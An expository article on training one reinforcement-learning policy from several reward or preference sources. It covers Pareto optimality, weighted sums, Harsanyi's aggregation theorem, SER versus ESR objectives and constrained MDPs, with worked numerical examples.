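# Learning one policy from several rewards or preference sources in reinforcement learning

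## One policy and several rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the actions that earned high reward more likely. Most practical problems have more than one reward, though textbooks usually assume only one. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir with a hydroelectric plant, whose operators want to produce energy, irrigate farms and avoid floods. Similarly, chatbot developers want answers that are helpful and harmless, but these goals conflict on some questions.

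The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking action a in state s. The return is the sum of the rewards from following a policy, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ so that later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high expected return.

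Text generation fits this framework. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) treats the prompt plus the tokens (word pieces) written so far as the state, and the next token as the action. Because the reward arrives only when the response is complete, for many purposes one can treat the whole response as a single action, and the policy as a probability for each possible response.

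Moving to several rewards changes one ingredient. The reward function now returns a list of numbers, the reward vector, with one entry per source. A source is whatever supplies one of the rewards: an objective, a person, a group of people, or a reward model (a network trained to score responses). The return becomes a list too, with entries

Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where rᵢ is the reward from source i and E denotes the average over everything random. With a single reward, any two policies either tie or have a winner. With a vector, one policy can do better for source 1 and worse for source 2, and then the returns alone do not settle which is best.

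### Three responses and two sources

Most of the difficulty already shows up in a problem with one prompt, three possible responses and two sources.

| Response | Reward from source 1 | Reward from source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | c | c |

Response C is a compromise, and c measures how good it is. The values c = 0.4, a poor compromise, and c = 0.8, a good one, are enough to show the range. A policy here consists of three probabilities, P(A), P(B) and P(C). Its expected return is P(A) + c·P(C) for source 1 and P(B) + c·P(C) for source 2.

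One policy dominates another when it does at least as well for every source and strictly better for at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal when no other policy dominates it, and the returns of all such policies make up the Pareto front. With c = 0.4, a coin flip between A and B earns (0.5, 0.5) and dominates "always C", which earns (0.4, 0.4). The Pareto-optimal policies are exactly those that never give C. With c = 0.8, "always C" dominates the coin flip, and a policy is Pareto-optimal as long as it does not mix A with B. A Pareto-optimal policy can still give one source nothing, as "always A" does for source 2 in both cases.

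The coin flip earns each source 0.5 only on average, since every individual response leaves one source with zero. Hayes and colleagues distinguish a criterion that judges the average returns from one that judges each outcome and then averages the judgments. In their example, a commuter with a flexible employer can make up for a late day with an early one, but a commuter who is fined for every late arrival cannot. If the judgment is the reward of the worse-off source, the coin flip scores 0.5 under the first criterion and 0 under the second, while C with c = 0.4 scores 0.4 under both. Expected return is standard in reinforcement learning, but it is a choice, and a patient who will undergo a treatment only once may reasonably object to it.

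### Occupancy measures

In problems with many steps, the action probabilities are an awkward description of a policy, because a change in an early state alters which states come later. The occupancy measure avoids this. It records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) E[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the visit happens and 0 otherwise, and the factor 1 − γ makes all the entries add up to 1. Expected return is then a dot product between occupancy and reward, in the form that Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, use:

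Jᵢ(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s,a) rᵢ(s,a), summed over all states and actions.

Suppose a robot has one state and can either sort parcels for a reward of (1, 0) or save battery for a reward of (0, 1). If γ = 0.9 and the robot sorts with probability 0.7, the occupancies are 0.7 and 0.3, and the return is 10 × (0.7, 0.3) = (7, 3).

A policy can be recovered from its occupancy measure by dividing d(s,a) by the total occupancy of state s, which gives the action probabilities there. An occupancy measure is valid exactly when its entries are non-negative and the discounted flow into each state equals the flow out. These conditions are linear, so the valid measures form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Returns are linear in occupancy, so the achievable returns also form a polytope. For the three responses, this polytope is a triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (c, c). The corner for C lies beyond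 the line joining A and B, as seen from the origin, when c = 0.8, and on the origin's side of that line when c = 0.4.

### Three situations that produce several rewards

The mathematics is the same wherever the rewards come from, but the right way to combine them depends on what they stand for.

In the simplest situation, a single designer has several objectives. For example, a wind-farm operator wants to generate power and limit turbine fatigue, and could in principle say how much wear an extra unit of power is worth. A good combination rule describes the operator's priorities, and the hard part is finding out what those are. The common practice, as Hayes and colleagues describe it, is to write one scalar reward, train, look at the behaviour and adjust the reward until the behaviour seems acceptable. They object that this is a half-blind search and that it leaves the trade-off to engineers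 who may not be the right people to make it. They cite two studies of a wet clutch, which has to engage both quickly and smoothly. One got acceptable results with a single scalar reward, but the other compared several ways of combining the two goals and found better policies than the first had reported.

Adding up the rewards of several people who want different things requires a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, start from the fact that a person's best policy stays the same if one doubles that person's reward or adds a constant to it, so watching someone act cannot reveal the scale of their reward. With c = 0.4, the sum of the two rewards is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0.8 for C. Doubling the rewards from source 1 makes A the only winner, with 2, although neither person's wishes have changed. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that a rule for combining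 people's rewards should not depend on such rescaling, and they turn to voting theory to find one.

Finally, the rewards may be imperfect measurements of one goal. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources*, imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always chooses cake. A method that learns from her words will confidently infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices will be just as confident that she prefers cake. Both methods are trying to infer the same person's preference, so their disagreement shows that at least one measurement is wrong.

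A rule that suits one of these situations can make no sense in another. When one designer chooses among the three responses with c = 0.4, the choice depends on priorities, and a designer who cannot accept a zero on either objective will pick C. For two people, the choice is also partly about fairness, and a coin flip between A and B has some appeal because each person gets their favourite half the time. Neither consideration applies to two measurements of one goal, because there are no separate objectives to rank or people to treat fairly. If exactly one source is right and nobody knows which, A is worth either 1 or 0, while C is worth 0.4 for certain. It may be sensible to find out which source is wrong before choosing a response.

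Hayes and colleagues make a version of this point against researchers who treat one person's objectives as voters, writing that "objectives are not agents". They argue that voting rules exist to balance the interests of separate individuals and don't capture how one person's objectives can differ in importance and interact with each other. They do allow that someone who cares about other people can treat each person's welfare as an objective.

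The distinction is less clear in real systems. A helpfulness score in language-model training is one of the developer's objectives, pools the judgments of many annotators, and measures helpfulness imperfectly. A rule for combining this score with other rewards therefore has to handle competing objectives, disagreement among annotators, and measurement error. This is one reason why people who argue about the best rule are often addressing different problems.

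A commenter on *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, asked why, if a function turns the reward vector into one number, that number shouldn't be called the objective. The commenter also gave two reasons to keep the vector: people can inspect it, and they can change how its rewards are combined while the system runs. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the first reason with a robot that has broken a vase. A single value function might show that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451, which explains very little. Separate values could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then disagree with the estimate or with the priorities.

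### From preferences to rewards

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though few can put a number on how helpful an answer is. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes the standard method for language models as fitting a reward model to such comparisons and then using it to train the language model with reinforcement learning.

The link between comparisons and rewards is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y) and sets the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ at

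P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. This is equivalent to minimising the average of −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences, and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value.

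The warning matters once there are several reward models. Only differences between scores enter the Bradley-Terry formula, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing, and the zero point has to be set by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for instance, makes the scores sum to zero. The unit depends on how consistently people choose. The gap between two answers' scores is 1 if 73% of annotators prefer one of them, and about 2.9 if 95% do. A reward model for helpfulness may therefore have a wider spread of scores than one for harmlessness merely because annotators agree more about what is helpful. Smith and colleagues list calibrating these scales, so that no objective dominates the rest, among the field's unsolved problems.

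The model also makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says it assumes that preferences are transitive, that a single score per response determines them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that it doesn't matter who made the comparison. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Suppose half the annotators judge the three responses as source 1 does and half as source 2 does. Their votes between A and B split evenly, so the pooled reward model gives them the same score. Annotators with no preference between A and B would produce the same result, so the conflict is lost before reinforcement learning begins.

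### KL divergence

Training against a learned reward usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, known as the reference policy. In the version that *One Model for All* (2026) sets out, the quantity to maximise is the reward minus β times log(π/π₀), where π is the policy in training, π₀ the earlier model and β the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own responses, that log ratio is a KL divergence. For two distributions p and q,

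KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y)/q(y) ).

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When π is the policy being trained and p is a target, KL(π‖p) is the reverse KL and KL(p‖π) is the forward KL. The penalty in language-model training is therefore a reverse KL, with the reference policy as p.

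Suppose the target gives each of two responses half the time. The table shows both divergences, in natural logarithms, as the policy shifts toward the first response.

| Policy π | Forward KL(p‖π) | Reverse KL(π‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| (1, 0) | infinite | 0.69 |

Forward KL averages over the target's responses, so the penalty is infinite if the policy never gives a response that the target gives half the time. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so the penalty for dropping that response can be as low as log 2, about 0.69. But reverse KL is infinite if the policy ever gives a response that the target never gives.

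In a problem with many states, each state has its own divergence, and these have to be averaged. Kubo and colleagues weight each state by how often the policy being trained visits it, which is again that policy's occupancy.

### How many policies to train

When there are several rewards, the aim is sometimes to learn a separate policy for each instead of one compromise policy, as when one simulated environment serves many tasks. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem for a finite MDP with M reward functions known in advance. The goal is to learn M policies, each within ε of the best possible return for its own reward, from as few episodes of interaction as possible.

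Learning each of the M rewards separately multiplies the number of episodes needed by M. But the rewards share the same transition probabilities, so an episode run for one reward also helps in learning the others. Chen and Zhang's algorithm keeps a single model of the transitions and works in phases. In each phase it computes a policy and an optimistic estimate of its value for every reward, then draws rewards at random and runs their policies. It then reruns those policies and uses the fresh data to compute a cautious estimate. A wide gap between the two estimates means that a reward needs more episodes. The algorithm multiplies that reward's probability of being drawn by exp(gap/H), where H is the length of an episode, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

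With S states and A actions, the number of episodes is of order S·A·H³·log M/ε², up to further logarithmic factors. Chen and Zhang prove a matching lower bound when log M is at most S. Some earlier methods had the same leading term but also an extra term that dominates when the accuracy target is loose. In tests on random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and 6 steps, increasing the number of rewards 32-fold, from 4 to 128, raised the number of episodes needed by a factor of 2.54, from about 1,240 to 3,153.

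So learning many policies takes surprisingly few resources, at least in small problems. It also avoids having to resolve the conflict between rewards. For the three responses, the result is one policy that always gives A and another that always gives B, whatever the value of c. But an operator who can run only one policy still has to choose between them.

Another option is to train one network that takes as input the weight a user gives to each reward. Kubo and colleagues feed the weights to the network alongside the state. Lee and colleagues write them into the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", and train on the sum of rewards weighted the same way. They asked one such model which animals a person could hunt for fun. It listed deer, ducks and others when all the weight was on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws when the weights were equal, and refused when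 all the weight was on harmlessness.

Training the single network takes much less compute. On one pair of objectives, with a 7-billion-parameter model, Lee and colleagues needed 101.94 GPU hours to train eleven separate models, one for each setting of the weights, 18.53 hours to train one expert per objective for later merging, and 8.95 hours to train the single network. However, the single network has to be trained on the right weights. Drawing them mostly from the middle of the range worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model able to reach only a narrow part of the Pareto front. Lee and colleagues therefore keep shifting the draws toward the weights on which the current policy performs worst. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) uses a small portfolio of policies, meant to cover the range of weights, instead of one model for everyone or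 one per user.

*One Model for All* argues for such steerable models on the grounds that the standard pipeline commits every user to one average preference, which the developer chose. This criticism is fair for a chatbot, since each user can have different weights without affecting anyone else. But a reservoir has only one set of gates, so the farmers downstream and the residents on the shore have to live with the same water level. Even if the network accepts any weights, someone still has to choose which ones to use for everybody.

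## Weighted sums of rewards and their limits

The simplest way to train one policy on several rewards is to add them up. The designer picks a non-negative weight wᵢ for each of the K sources, usually with the weights summing to 1, and trains on the single reward

r_w(s,a) = w₁r₁(s,a) + … + w_K r_K(s,a).

This is linear scalarisation. Discounted sums and averages are both linear, so the expected return under r_w is the same weighted sum of the separate returns, w₁J₁(π) + … + w_K J_K(π). Scalarising gives an ordinary MDP with one reward, which any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve. Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, give this as the main reason for the method's popularity.

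In the three-response problem, let source 1 have weight w and source 2 have weight 1 − w. Response A then scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores c for any w. With c = 0.8, C has the highest score for every w between 0.2 and 0.8. With c = 0.4, it never does, because the larger of w and 1 − w is always at least 0.5.

### The shape of the achievable returns

Whether varying the weights can find every policy worth having depends on the shape of the set of achievable returns. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of expected returns is convex when policies may randomise, and there is a short proof using the occupancy measure.

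Let π₁ and π₂ be two policies with occupancy measures d₁ and d₂, and let d = λd₁ + (1 − λ)d₂ for some λ between 0 and 1. The conditions for a valid occupancy measure are linear, so d also satisfies them and is the occupancy measure of some policy π. Returns are linear in occupancy, so J(π) = λJ(π₁) + (1 − λ)J(π₂). As λ goes from 0 to 1, J(π) covers the whole segment between J(π₁) and J(π₂).

In state s, the policy π follows π₁ with probability λd₁(s) / (λd₁(s) + (1 − λ)d₂(s)) and π₂ otherwise, where dᵢ(s) is the total occupancy of s under πᵢ. If λ = 0.5, and π₁ spends 80% of its discounted time in a state where π₂ spends 20%, then π follows π₁ there with probability 0.8. Because of this weighting by occupancy, π usually differs from a plain average of the two policies' action probabilities. An easier way to get the same expected return is to choose π₁ with probability λ, or π₂ otherwise,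 before each episode and follow that policy to the end.

In a finite MDP, each corner of the occupancy polytope is the unique optimum for some reward function. Every reward function has a deterministic optimal policy, so each corner must come from a deterministic policy, as *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) argues. The corners of the return polytope also come from deterministic policies. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) prove this for discounted returns in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?*, and Luo and Pappas prove it for long-run average costs.

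### Which policies the weights can find

When policies may randomise, every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights. If a policy's return v is Pareto-optimal, no achievable return lies in the region that dominates v. Both that region and the achievable set are convex, so a flat surface through v (a straight line, with two sources) separates them. The direction perpendicular to this surface gives the weights for which v scores highest. None of these weights can be negative, because the dominating region extends upwards without limit for every source. They can all be chosen to be strictly positive, because the achievable set is a polytope. If a source had zero weight, policies that differ only in their return from that source would tie, and training might return a dominated one.

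However, training with weights for which a policy is optimal can still fail to find that policy. With c = 0.4, the coin flip between A and B is optimal when w = 0.5, but so are "always A", "always B" and every other mixture of the two, which all score 0.5. At w = 0.51, only "always A" is optimal. With c = 0.8, C stays optimal as w moves from 0.3 to 0.7, but just above 0.8 the best policy switches to A. A designer who adjusts the weights in small steps should therefore expect long stretches with no effect, followed by sudden changes.

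This also makes it hard to map the Pareto front by trying many weights. Li and colleagues point out that with three or more sources, sampled weights can miss whole pieces of the front, and that even a complete list of corners does not directly show which ones belong to the same face. Their algorithm solves a single weighted problem to find one corner and then moves along the front. Because deterministic policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in just one state, it only has to compare each policy with those that change one action. The algorithm takes one round per corner, and there can be many corners. It also needs a fully known MDP.

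If the policy must be deterministic, the convexity proof fails, because the mixture d generally belongs to a policy that randomises. The achievable returns are then a finite set of points. With c = 0.4, "always C" becomes Pareto-optimal, since neither A nor B dominates it and the coin flip is no longer allowed, but it doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) give a multi-step example in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*. A robot taxi in its home neighbourhood has three time steps left before it must recharge. In each step it can either complete one ride within the neighbourhood it is in or drive between home and a second neighbourhood. It can therefore complete three rides at home (3, 0), two in the second neighbourhood (0, 2), or one in each (1, 1). If home rides have weight w and rides in the second neighbourhood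 have weight 1 − w, the balanced plan always scores 1. Staying at home scores 3w, which exceeds 1 when w is above 1/3, and going straight to the second neighbourhood scores 2(1 − w), which exceeds 1 when w is below 1/2. Every w meets at least one of these conditions, so one of the extreme plans always scores higher than the balanced one.

Randomising does even better on average. If the taxi stays at home on 40% of shifts and goes straight to the second neighbourhood on the rest, each neighbourhood gets 1.2 rides per shift, which dominates (1, 1). But on every shift, one neighbourhood gets no rides.

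### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

For rewards that come from different people, there is also a principled argument for the weighted sum. The economist John Harsanyi published it as a theorem in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes, and a policy is a lottery in this sense because it gives each possible episode a probability. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, state the theorem with three premises:

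- **Individual rationality:** each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory.
- **Social rationality:** the preferences of the "social observer", whoever ranks the lotteries on behalf of the group, satisfy the same axioms.
- **Pareto:** if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers the first and nobody prefers the second, the observer prefers the first.

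*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four such axioms. A person can compare any two lotteries, and the comparisons are transitive. Mixing both lotteries with the same third one does not change which is better (independence). And if one lottery is better than a second, which is better than a third, some mixtures of the best and worst are better than the middle one and others are worse (continuity). Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

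By the theorem, the observer's utility is W = a₁U₁ + … + aₙUₙ + b, where Uᵢ is person i's utility and the weights aᵢ are positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who each receive either a fruit they like or a coconut, which they both like least. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the good fruit or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the good fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has a 50% chance of the good fruit in both lotteries, and so does Bob. Both are indifferent, so by the Pareto premise the observer is too. Setting W to 0 when both get coconuts gives

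½W(both get good fruit) = ½W(only Ann does) + ½W(only Bob does).

Multiplying by 2 shows that W is a sum of one term for Ann and one for Bob. When Bob gets a coconut for certain, the Pareto premise implies that the observer ranks lotteries exactly as Ann does, so Ann's term is a positive multiple of her utility. By the same reasoning, Bob's term is a positive multiple of his utility.

Critics have challenged all three premises. One objection to the premise of individual rationality is that everyone has to accept the same probabilities for the lotteries. Mongin and Pivato describe how the theorem becomes an impossibility result when people have their own beliefs. If Ann, Bob and the observer all maximise expected utility by their own probabilities, the Pareto premise holds, and Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of options the same way, then Ann and Bob must have either the same utilities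 or identical beliefs.

Suppose, for example, that Ann gains 20 from a project if it rains and loses 10 if it does not, while Bob's payoffs are reversed. Ann puts the chance of rain at 60% and Bob puts it at 40%, so each expects to gain 8. Both support the project, but only because they disagree about the weather. Mongin calls this "spurious unanimity", and it is not obvious that an observer should defer to it. The difficulty arises when people disagree about what a policy will do, but not in an MDP with agreed transition probabilities.

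The best-known objection to social rationality comes from the economist Peter Diamond. Suppose the sources in the three-response problem are two people with equal weights. The weighted sum is the same for "always A" as for a coin flip between A and B. Diamond would prefer the coin flip, because it gives the second person a chance. The independence axiom rules out this preference, since an observer who is indifferent between A and B must be indifferent between A and a mixture of A and B. Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Amartya Sen pointed out that this begs the question of what those standards are.

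People who care about equal outcomes have reason to reject the Pareto premise. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, a coin toss decides which of two people gets 81 and which gets 9, so each expects 45. In an alternative toss, one gets 64 and the other 25, so each expects 44.5. Both people prefer the first toss, so the premise requires the observer to prefer it too, even though the second always gives a more equal result. The same conflict arises with c = 0.4. Each person expects 0.5 from the coin flip and only 0.4 from C, but C is the only response that leaves nobody with zero.

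Someone who accepts all three premises still has to choose the weights. Multiplying Ann's utility by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the observer's ranking unchanged, so the theorem does not supply the common scale that Alamdari and colleagues found missing. Sen and John Weymark also argued that these utilities describe attitudes to risk and may not measure well-being. If each person's utility is the square root of their well-being, the sum of utilities is 4.47 when two people have 5 units of well-being each and 3.16 when one has 10 and the other has none, although total well-being is the same. Greaves replies in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that "well-being" had no precise numerical scale before decision theory provided one, so Harsanyi was entitled to define the scale by utility.

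In reinforcement learning, the sources may discount the future at different rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies Harsanyi's theorem to value functions and concludes that the combined reward must then depend on more than the current state and action. If source 1 has a discount factor of 0.5 and source 2 has 0.9, the weight of source 2 relative to source 1 grows by a factor of 1.8 at every step. After ten steps it is about 357 times its starting value, so r_w with fixed weights cannot represent the sum of the two returns.

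### Two orders of averaging

Let Rᵢ be the discounted total reward from source i in one episode. A designer who finds weighted sums too restrictive can instead use a non-linear function f of these returns, such as their minimum or product. It then matters whether the designer applies f before or after averaging over episodes, as in Hayes and colleagues' example of two commuters.

- **Scalarised expected return (SER)** is f(E[R₁], …, E[R_K]), which applies the function to the averages.
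- **Expected scalarised return (ESR)** is E[f(R₁, …, R_K)], which applies the function to each episode and then averages the results.

The two are equal when f is a weighted sum. Otherwise, they can have different optimal policies, as *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) notes. The table adds two policies to the earlier comparison of the coin flip and C, with c = 0.4 and the minimum as f.

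| Policy | Average returns | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A or B, equally often | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| C half the time, A and B a quarter each | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| Always C | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The even mixture of A and B is the best policy under SER. Only C contributes anything to ESR, so the best policy under ESR always gives C.

The gap can be just as large in longer problems. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes a policy that earns 50% more than another on both objectives in expectation. ESR still favours the other policy, because the first policy's scalarised return is zero in every episode.

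Harsanyi's theorem helps explain why people disagree about which order is right. Suppose the sources are two people who each care about their own expected return. Under SER with the minimum, the even mixture ranks above both A and B. Diamond wanted this result, but the independence axiom forbids it. ESR satisfies the axiom because it is an expected utility, but it violates the Pareto premise by selecting C even though both people expect more from the mixture. A weighted sum with positive weights satisfies both premises, and by the theorem it is the only rule that does.

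In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues recommend ESR when a policy will run only once or its effects are irreversible, as with a rescue robot or a government budget. They consider SER more suitable when a policy's value comes from many runs. For the taxi, the choice depends on whether residents mind having no service on a given shift if the monthly totals are fair.

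### Training for the scalarised expected return

Luo and Pappas show that under SER, if f always increases when any one return does, its optimum still lies on the Pareto front, and a mixture of at most K deterministic policies achieves it. Two sources therefore need at most two deterministic policies. Their example of a non-linear trade-off is a sensor whose hardware wear grows more than proportionally with how often it transmits.

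But no fixed reward expresses a non-linear function of the average returns. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) studies a class of problems that includes SER with a smooth concave f, whose slope falls as returns rise. Its method uses the slope of the objective at the current policy as a temporary reward, updates the policy, and recalculates the slope. Suppose f is the sum of the square roots of the two returns, and the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. The slopes are 1/(2√0.9) and 1/(2√0.1), so the next update weights the reward from source 2 three times as heavily as the reward from source 1. When A and B are equally common, the weights are equal. With c = 0.4, this equal mixture is the optimal policy, and fixed weights could not have singled it out.

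### Why the Bellman recursion fails under ESR

Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman recursion. Without discounting, and with t steps left, it is

V(s,t) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + E V(s′, t − 1) ],

where s′ is the next state. The value of a state is the best immediate reward plus the value of what follows. Past rewards do not appear in the formula, because they add the same constant to every plan and so cannot change which plan is best.

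Under ESR with a non-linear f, past rewards can change which plan is best. Peng and colleagues give an example in which f is the product of the two reward totals. From some state, one plan will earn (1, 1) and another (10, 0). If the agent has earned nothing so far, the products are 1 and 0, so the first plan is better. If it has already earned (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), with products of 11 and 100, so the second plan is better. The state is the same in both cases, so no rule based on the state alone can always choose the better plan.

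Their solution is to include the accumulated reward vector R in the recursion. With T steps in total and t remaining, the optimal value is

V(s, R, 0) = f(R),

V(s, R, t) = max over a of E V(s′, R + γ^(T−t) r(s,a), t − 1).

The function f now applies only once, at the end of the episode, when all the rewards are known. In the taxi example, f is the product, and the recursion works backwards from the last step. If the taxi has completed one ride at home and is in the second neighbourhood with one step left, it should take a ride there, for a final value of 1. So if it is at home with two steps left and one ride done, it should drive across. At the start, with three steps left and no rides done, it should take a ride at home. The best action at home therefore changes during the episode.

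Discounted rewards can take a huge number of values, so the exact table would be too large. The algorithm that Peng and colleagues propose, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), rounds each accumulated total down to a multiple of a chosen spacing α. Rounding does little harm if f is smooth enough that similar totals get similar scores. To state the guarantee, let δ be a distance within which two reward vectors always have values of f that differ by less than ε. With K sources and α = δ/(TK), RAVI finds a policy whose ESR is within ε of the best possible, in time of order

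|S|²·|A|·(K·T²/δ)^K,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. A method that considered every possible history would need time that grows like |S|^T. RAVI avoids this, but its cost is exponential in the number of sources. With a spacing of 1 and up to 100 units of reward from each source, the grid has about 10,000 points for two sources and 10 billion for five.

The guarantee also requires known transition probabilities and deterministic rewards. When the transition probabilities are unknown, Peng and colleagues combine RAVI with an exploration procedure. The combined method is still polynomial in the number of states and actions and exponential in the number of sources.

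The test of RAVI used a simulated taxi world, a 15 × 15 grid with two to five queues of passengers and 100 time steps. With the geometric mean of the queues' totals (Nash welfare) as f, RAVI scored 7.56 for two queues, against 6.41 for the best alternative, and 2.31 against 1.18 for five queues. Training on an equally weighted sum scored zero in both cases. But with the minimum as f and two queues, RAVI scored 3.00, while a method that alternated between the best policies for each queue scored 4.07. The tests used a much coarser discretization than the guarantee requires, so this result does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that the guarantee may not hold at settings that are practical to compute.

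Chouaki and colleagues also track accumulated reward, but they replace the table with a neural network that predicts a joint probability distribution over the future returns from all the sources. To choose an action, the algorithm adds the rewards collected so far to each possible future return, applies f, and averages the results. This makes large state spaces manageable, but the number of possible combinations of returns grows exponentially with the number of sources. With 50 possible returns per source, the network needs 2,500 combinations for two sources and 6.25 million for four.

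When all the rewards arrive together at the end, as they usually do for a language model's response, the designer needs none of this and can apply f to the scores of the complete response and use the result as an ordinary reward. With c = 0.4 and the minimum as f, A and B each get 0 and C gets 0.4, so standard training will favour C, which it would not do with any weighted sum of the original rewards.

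## Rewards treated as constraints

A designer who uses a weighted sum has to say how much of one reward is worth a unit of another. It is often easier to say how much of a reward is enough. The reservoir's operators may not know how many megawatt-hours would make up for a flood, but they may know the highest flood risk they will accept. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) expresses this by maximising one reward and setting a minimum level bᵢ for each of the others:

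maximise J₁(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≥ bᵢ for i = 2, …, K.

A cost that must stay below a limit fits the same form after a change of sign.

Suppose c = 0.8 in the three-response problem, and source 2 must average at least 0.5. Source 2 averages 0 if the policy always gives A and 0.8 if it always gives C. Since 0.8 is above the required level, the policy can replace some of C with A. If it gives C with probability p and A otherwise, source 2 averages 0.8p. The smallest p that meets the requirement is 0.625, and source 1 then averages 0.375 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.875. Using B would lower source 1's average.

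*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) writes the CMDP as a linear program over occupancy measures. The constraint cuts through the polytope of achievable returns, and the best remaining point is often on an edge between two corners, as it is here. So the optimal policy of a CMDP usually has to randomise, which is never necessary in an ordinary MDP.

### The multiplier as an adjustable weight

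The standard method of solving a CMDP uses the Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint:

L(π, λ) = J₁(π) + Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

The solution of the constrained problem is the policy that does best against an opponent who sees the policy and picks the multipliers that make L smallest. If the policy meets every level, no bracket is negative, so the opponent can do no better than set every multiplier to zero, and L equals J₁. If the policy misses a level, the opponent can make L as negative as they like by raising that level's multiplier.

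L is linear in the occupancy measure and in the multipliers, so the value stays the same if the opponent has to move first. The usual proof assumes Slater's condition, which Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, state as the existence of a policy that exceeds every required level by some margin. Once the multipliers are fixed, the bᵢ terms are constants, and the best policy is the one that maximises the ordinary reward r₁ + Σ λᵢrᵢ. The multipliers are just weights, and training can adjust them with step size η:

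λᵢ ← max(0, λᵢ − η(Jᵢ(π) − bᵢ)).

A reward below its level gains weight, and a reward above its level loses weight.

In the example, the combined reward is 1 for A, λ for B and 0.8 + 0.8λ for C. A and C tie at λ = 0.25, which is the correct multiplier. The multiplier is also the rate at which source 1's return falls as the required level rises. Raising the required level from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers source 1's return from 0.875 to 0.85, or 0.25 per unit of required level.

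### Why training can oscillate

No fixed weight singles out a mixture, as with the earlier weighted sums. A is best just below λ = 0.25 and C is best just above it. At 0.25 they tie, and even mixtures that violate the constraint are optimal. A designer who knew the right multiplier therefore still could not get the right policy by training with it. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that this would work the "Scalarization Fallacy".

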